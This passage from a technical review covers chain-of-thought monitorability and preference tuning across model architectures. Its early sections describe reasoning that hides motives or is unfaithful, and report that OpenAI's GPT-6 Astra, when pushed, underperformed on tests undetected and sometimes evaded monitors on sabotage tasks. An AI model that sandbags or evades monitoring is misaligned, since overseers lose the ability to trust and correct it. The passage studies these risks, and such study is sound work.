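The depth argument, however, applies only to the part of a calculation that doesn't fit into the model's layers. Planning an attack on a computer system may take thousands of steps, but deciding to attempt it may take very few, so the written reasoning can contain the whole plan and leave out the motive. Deciding to give a deliberately bad answer may also take very few steps.

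The tokens also don't have to mean what they appear to mean. In the cup problem, a model could write the names of five animals instead of five colours, and the calculation would work just as well. RLVR does little to prevent this, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not a person can follow the reasoning.

Reasoning can also be readable but unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons are not the ones that produced the answer. If a user hints at an answer, the model may settle on it in the first pass and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Preference tuning could make this worse if labelers or a reward model judged the reasoning, since training would then favour reasoning that looks good.

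*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures of written reasoning: legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow it, and coverage, which is how completely it includes what the reader needs to reach the answer. Another language model scores both, so the measures take little effort to use. But neither shows that the original model used the reasoning it wrote, since an invented derivation can be both clear and complete.

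### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

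OpenAI said the evidence of evasion came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Astra's monitorability also fell outside the adversarial tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card that reports decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage, which reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". If that comparison is between outputs of similar length, shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decline. The trend seems to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2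 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

Astra also seems to need written reasoning less. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

A change in architecture may be part of the cause. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Astra passes tokens through some of its layers more than once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He also said the depth of Astra's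 computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Doubling the number of layers can much more than double the length of the calculation a model can do. In the cup example, going from 60 to 120 layers allows 30 rounds of pairing instead of 15, which raises the limit from 32,768 swaps to about a billion. If a calculation can't be done in pairs, twice as many layers allow only about twice as many steps. More capable models may also use their layers better, and the published comparisons with Sol don't separate this from the effect of the architecture.

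### Looped and latent reasoning

In a looped transformer, a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes a token:

$$h^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{Block}\big(h^{(i)}\big)$$

Suppose a 60-layer model runs its middle 20 layers four times. Each token then passes through 120 layers, but the model stores parameters for only 60. The intermediate results stay in vectors of thousands of numbers, which researchers can only partly read with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

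Kahn reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping alone can't explain this reduction, since running 100 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 200 layers once. Looping does save memory, and a looped model may also need fewer written tokens.

In one version of latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer in place of a sampled token's embedding. The model no longer has to reduce that vector to a single token between steps, but these steps also produce no text that a monitor could read.

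How far these designs weaken the case for monitoring depends on how many times the loop runs. If that number is fixed, the depth is still constant and the TC⁰ bound still applies, so the model would still have to write out its reasoning on a long enough problem. That requirement goes away if the number of repetitions can grow with the problem. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can perform any deterministic calculation that written reasoning can, in the same number of steps. With a logarithmic number of steps, they can do strictly more than written reasoning can.

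When latent reasoning feeds a model's final vector into the next position, that position can't start until the previous one has finished, even during training. The 2017 transformer was designed to remove this problem with recurrence. Looping a block of layers within each position avoids it, because all positions can go through the block together. This may make looping easier to adopt at large scale.

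Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies may copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would probably have to cover training as well as the number of loops, because RLVR rewards a correct answer equally whether the model worked it out in writing or in its hidden vectors, and so does not encourage the model to keep its reasoning in the text.

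## Preference tuning on other architectures

Looped models reuse the transformer's layers, while mixtures of experts replace the feed-forward layer, recurrent models replace attention, and diffusion models don't generate text from left to right. If an effect of tuning still appears after a part is replaced, that part can't be its only cause.

### Routing mismatch in mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. This routing causes trouble in reinforcement learning, which usually runs two programs with the same parameters, one to generate answers quickly and the other to compute gradients. The two programs' results differ slightly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the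 small numbers are added first.

An ordinary feed-forward layer turns a small numerical error into a small change in its output, but a router can turn it into a large one. If two experts have scores of 1.3001 and 1.3000 and only one can fill the last place, an error of 0.0002 can reverse their order and send the token through different weights.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in an inference program, then ran the same 20 million or so tokens through a training program. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model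 without experts. The models also differ in size, but making the training program use the experts recorded during inference lowered the larger model's divergence to 0.00075, so routing explains most of the gap between the models.

The mismatch corrupts the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio for a token into two factors:

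$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability in the program that generated the answer, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability in the training program with the same parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability after some updates. Suppose these are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12. The full ratio is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, but the original versions of PPO and GRPO use only the second factor, so they treat the token as 20% more likely than when it was generated, although it is 40% less likely.

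Routing can also make the second factor jump. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that with each update, a similar Qwen3 model switched roughly 10% of the experts it used for the same answer.

In one of Ma and colleagues' uncorrected runs, the gap between the two programs grew until their probabilities differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens, and training collapsed. When the researchers replayed the recorded routing, the share of such tokens stayed below 0.01%.

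### Ways to correct the mismatch

One remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by the neglected first factor, up to a cap. In the example, this would halve the update. The method corrects the size of the update but does not change the routing.

GSPO, the method introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

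$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

The ratio $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If routing changes double the probabilities of 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer and halve those of 50 others, 100 token ratios move far outside PPO's usual limits, but $s$ is still 1. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that $s$ therefore stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. That depends on the increases and decreases cancelling out. If all 100 tokens doubled in probability, $s$ would be 1.07, well above GSPO's clipping limit of about 1.0004. GSPO discards about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster in its developers' tests.

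Rollout routing replay records which experts each token used during sampling and makes the training program use the same experts. The training program still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning. In Ma and colleagues' test, replay slowed training by 3.45%.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on four mathematics tests, taking the best average score in each run of up to 180 steps. With eight updates per batch of answers, GRPO peaked at 48.8 and collapsed at step 120. GSPO reached 66.8, GRPO with replay 68.1, and GSPO with replay 69.0, all without collapsing. With one update per batch, GRPO peaked at 62.2 and truncated importance sampling at 66.2, and both runs collapsed, while the run with replay peaked at 71.8 and did not collapse.

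Zheng and colleagues got a different result in much longer experiments. With one update per batch, importance sampling alone worked best. Replay brought the two programs closer together but didn't improve the scores, and without importance sampling the model collapsed even with replay. With several updates per batch, both replay and clipping became necessary. They suggest that the earlier runs were too short, and that their own 8-bit sampling was a harder test than Ma and colleagues' 16-bit sampling.

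A later study, *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also used 8-bit sampling. It tested replay, importance sampling and a new method that discards the 8% of answers whose use of experts differs most between the two programs. The table gives the average of each method's best scores on the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions. In asynchronous training, the model keeps writing answers while its parameters change, so some answers come from an outdated version.

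| Training | GRPO | With replay | With importance sampling | With importance sampling and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

Replay again didn't help with one update per batch, but it did help when the answers were more out of date. The filtering results look promising, but Jin and colleagues didn't test replay together with importance sampling, so the table can't show that filtering is better than replay. Their measure also compares only the total use of each expert over an answer. If one token moves from expert A to B and another moves from B to A, the totals stay the same and the measure doesn't detect the change.

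Replay has its own drawback, because the finished model will select experts without a recorded route. If the current router would select an expert that the recorded route leaves out, that expert gets no gradient from the token. *PR2* (2026) raises the same concern about experts that later updates would activate.

Developers have nevertheless adopted replay. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek has used a version of it since its March 2025 model and found it crucial for stability. But in a test of the training system *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%, while the rewards followed the same course without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that replay may do little in asynchronous training, where the two programs differ for many other reasons.

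Most of these experiments used RLVR on mathematics, not human preferences. The mechanism should be the same with a reward model, because the ratio doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. DPO avoids the mismatch between programs if it gets all the probabilities it needs from the training program. The policy and the reference model could still route a token differently, but these experiments didn't measure how much that matters.

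### Recurrent and hybrid models

DPO, PPO and GRPO need token probabilities and their gradients, and a model with recurrent layers can supply both. In a recurrent layer, however, the gradient reaches earlier text only by passing back through every later update to the layer's running summary of the text. If each update keeps 99% of the old contents, only 0.7% of the signal remains after 500 tokens, compared with 61% if each keeps 99.9%. It could therefore be hard to teach a layer whose summary fades quickly to follow early instructions, though in a hybrid model the attention layers still give the gradient a direct route to them.

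Nvidia has tuned hybrid models with the usual sequence of methods. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of mixtures of experts that combine attention with Mamba layers, which are recurrent. The smallest, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, and RLHF. For the RLHF of a larger, 120-billion-parameter model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a reward model based on a Qwen3 mixture of experts, which has full attention and no Mamba layers. The policy and the reward model can have different architectures because the policy gradient uses only the reward model's score.

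Zheng and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a small early version of Qwen3-Next, Alibaba's hybrid. They started from three versions, each fine-tuned on the answers of a different stronger model, and all three ended up with similar scores. They reused a training recipe, including a form of routing replay, from their work on a model with full attention. So RLVR can work on a hybrid without a special algorithm, though this experiment had no matching full-attention model for comparison.

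Numerical differences between the sampling and training programs can also make reinforcement learning unstable in hybrids. Ma and colleagues cite MiniMax's finding that this happened with M1, its June 2025 hybrid. MiniMax reduced the problem by computing the output layer in 32-bit precision. Transformers have the same output layer, so this is not good evidence that recurrence caused the instability.

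MiniMax later returned to full attention, mainly because hybrids were weaker at multi-step reasoning. Its reasons concern the model's capabilities and don't show that hybrids respond worse to preference data.

The layout of a hybrid also matters. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into several kinds of hybrid under the same training setup. The paper's own design keeps full attention only in the heads that matter most for retrieval. With seven recurrent heads for every attention head, it did as well on long texts as a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The conversion used distillation and training on long texts, not preference tuning, but the results show that two hybrids can differ considerably before preference tuning begins.

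A controlled test of preference tuning would pretrain a hybrid and a full-attention model of the same size on the same data, then tune both on the same comparisons. It would measure how well both models follow early instructions in long conversations, along with sycophancy, forgetting and loss of diversity. Nvidia reports that Nemotron Nano is more accurate than comparable models, but those models also differ in data and training, so the Nemotron models can't replace such a test.

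### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model usually starts with an answer in which every position is masked. The network predicts all the missing tokens at once, without a causal mask, and the software keeps some of the predictions. The next pass predicts the rest, with the kept tokens as context. If each pass fills in ten tokens, an answer of 500 tokens takes 50 passes instead of about 500.

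The faster way diffusion models write makes their answers harder to score. A standard decoder can compute the exact probability of an existing answer in one pass, because it can write the tokens in only one order. A diffusion model could have filled in the same tokens in many orders, about $10^{158}$ for 100 tokens filled in one at a time.

A model generating a two-token answer might give the first token a probability of 0.5 and then the second 0.8, for a product of 0.4. In the other order, it might give the second token 0.2 and then the first 0.5, for a product of 0.1. If the software picks the order at random, the answer's true probability is the average, 0.25.

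Preference methods usually replace the log-probability with an estimate that is easier to compute:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(y_i \mid x, \tilde y)\right]$$

The developer picks a random masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability to get $\tilde y$, and adds up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. Dividing by $t$ makes up for the tokens that stayed visible. Averaged over many masks, the right-hand side equals the average log-probability over all orders. In the example, this average is the logarithm of 0.20, slightly below the true value. The average and the true value would be equal if every order gave the same product.

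For DPO, the developer replaces the four log-probabilities in the loss with such estimates, as in LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion model from 2025. Estimates from only a few masks are noisy, and the noise doesn't average out. Suppose the chosen answer's true score is 2 points above the rejected one's, so the pair should get a weight of 0.12. If the estimated lead is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the average weight is 0.26, more than twice what it should be. Pairs the model already separates then get too much weight in training.

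Averaging over more masks reduces the noise, but each mask needs another pass through the network. Using the same masks for the policy and the reference model reduces the noise in the difference between their estimates without extra passes. If an unusually hard mask lowers one estimate by 30 and the other by 29, the error in their difference is only 1.

PPO and GRPO are more sensitive to this noise because they use probability ratios. An error of 1 in an answer's log-probability changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7, far more than a clipping limit of 20% allows. GSPO divides the log-probability by the answer's length, which shrinks the error but shrinks real changes in the policy by the same factor.

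### Which findings depend on the transformer

These designs make it possible to sort many of the effects of tuning by the part of the system that each one needs.

| Finding | What it depends on | What happens in other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions lose weight in long texts through dilution | Softmax attention | Recurrent layers lose details through fading and overwriting |
| Induction heads copy exact tokens from far back | Attention | Recurrent layers retrieve less precisely |
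| One pass gives an answer's exact probability | Left-to-right prediction | Diffusion models need estimates |
| Sampling dominates the cost of on-policy training | Token-by-token generation | Diffusion models can need fewer passes |
| Safety tuning fades later in the answer | Not settled | It also fades in diffusion models |
| Tuning reduces diversity and calibration | The objective | Any distribution over answers is affected |
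| New training damages old abilities | Shared parameters | A small network without attention also forgot |
| Few stored weights change | Mostly rounding and small steps | Any network stored in bfloat16 should show it |

Written reasoning doesn't fit neatly into one group. It adds depth because the model feeds its earlier output back into the first layer. A diffusion model also does this on every pass. A recurrent summary carries results forward without written tokens, but if its update rule allows parallel training, it would be subject to the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal suggested for all such architectures.

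Prompt injection can also occur in models without attention. A recurrent or diffusion model that receives instructions and documents as one sequence has to infer who wrote each part. Role vectors and rotated embeddings could help these models too, because they act before the first layer, while a penalty on attention scores works only in models that use attention.

There is too little evidence to decide whether the findings about features extend to other architectures. Lee and colleagues' toxic units and Nadaf's persona directions were both found in transformers. The proposed explanations, that small weight changes add up and that training strengthens features already present, would apply to any large pretrained network. Testing them would require repeating the same interventions on a recurrent model and a diffusion model, before and after preference tuning.
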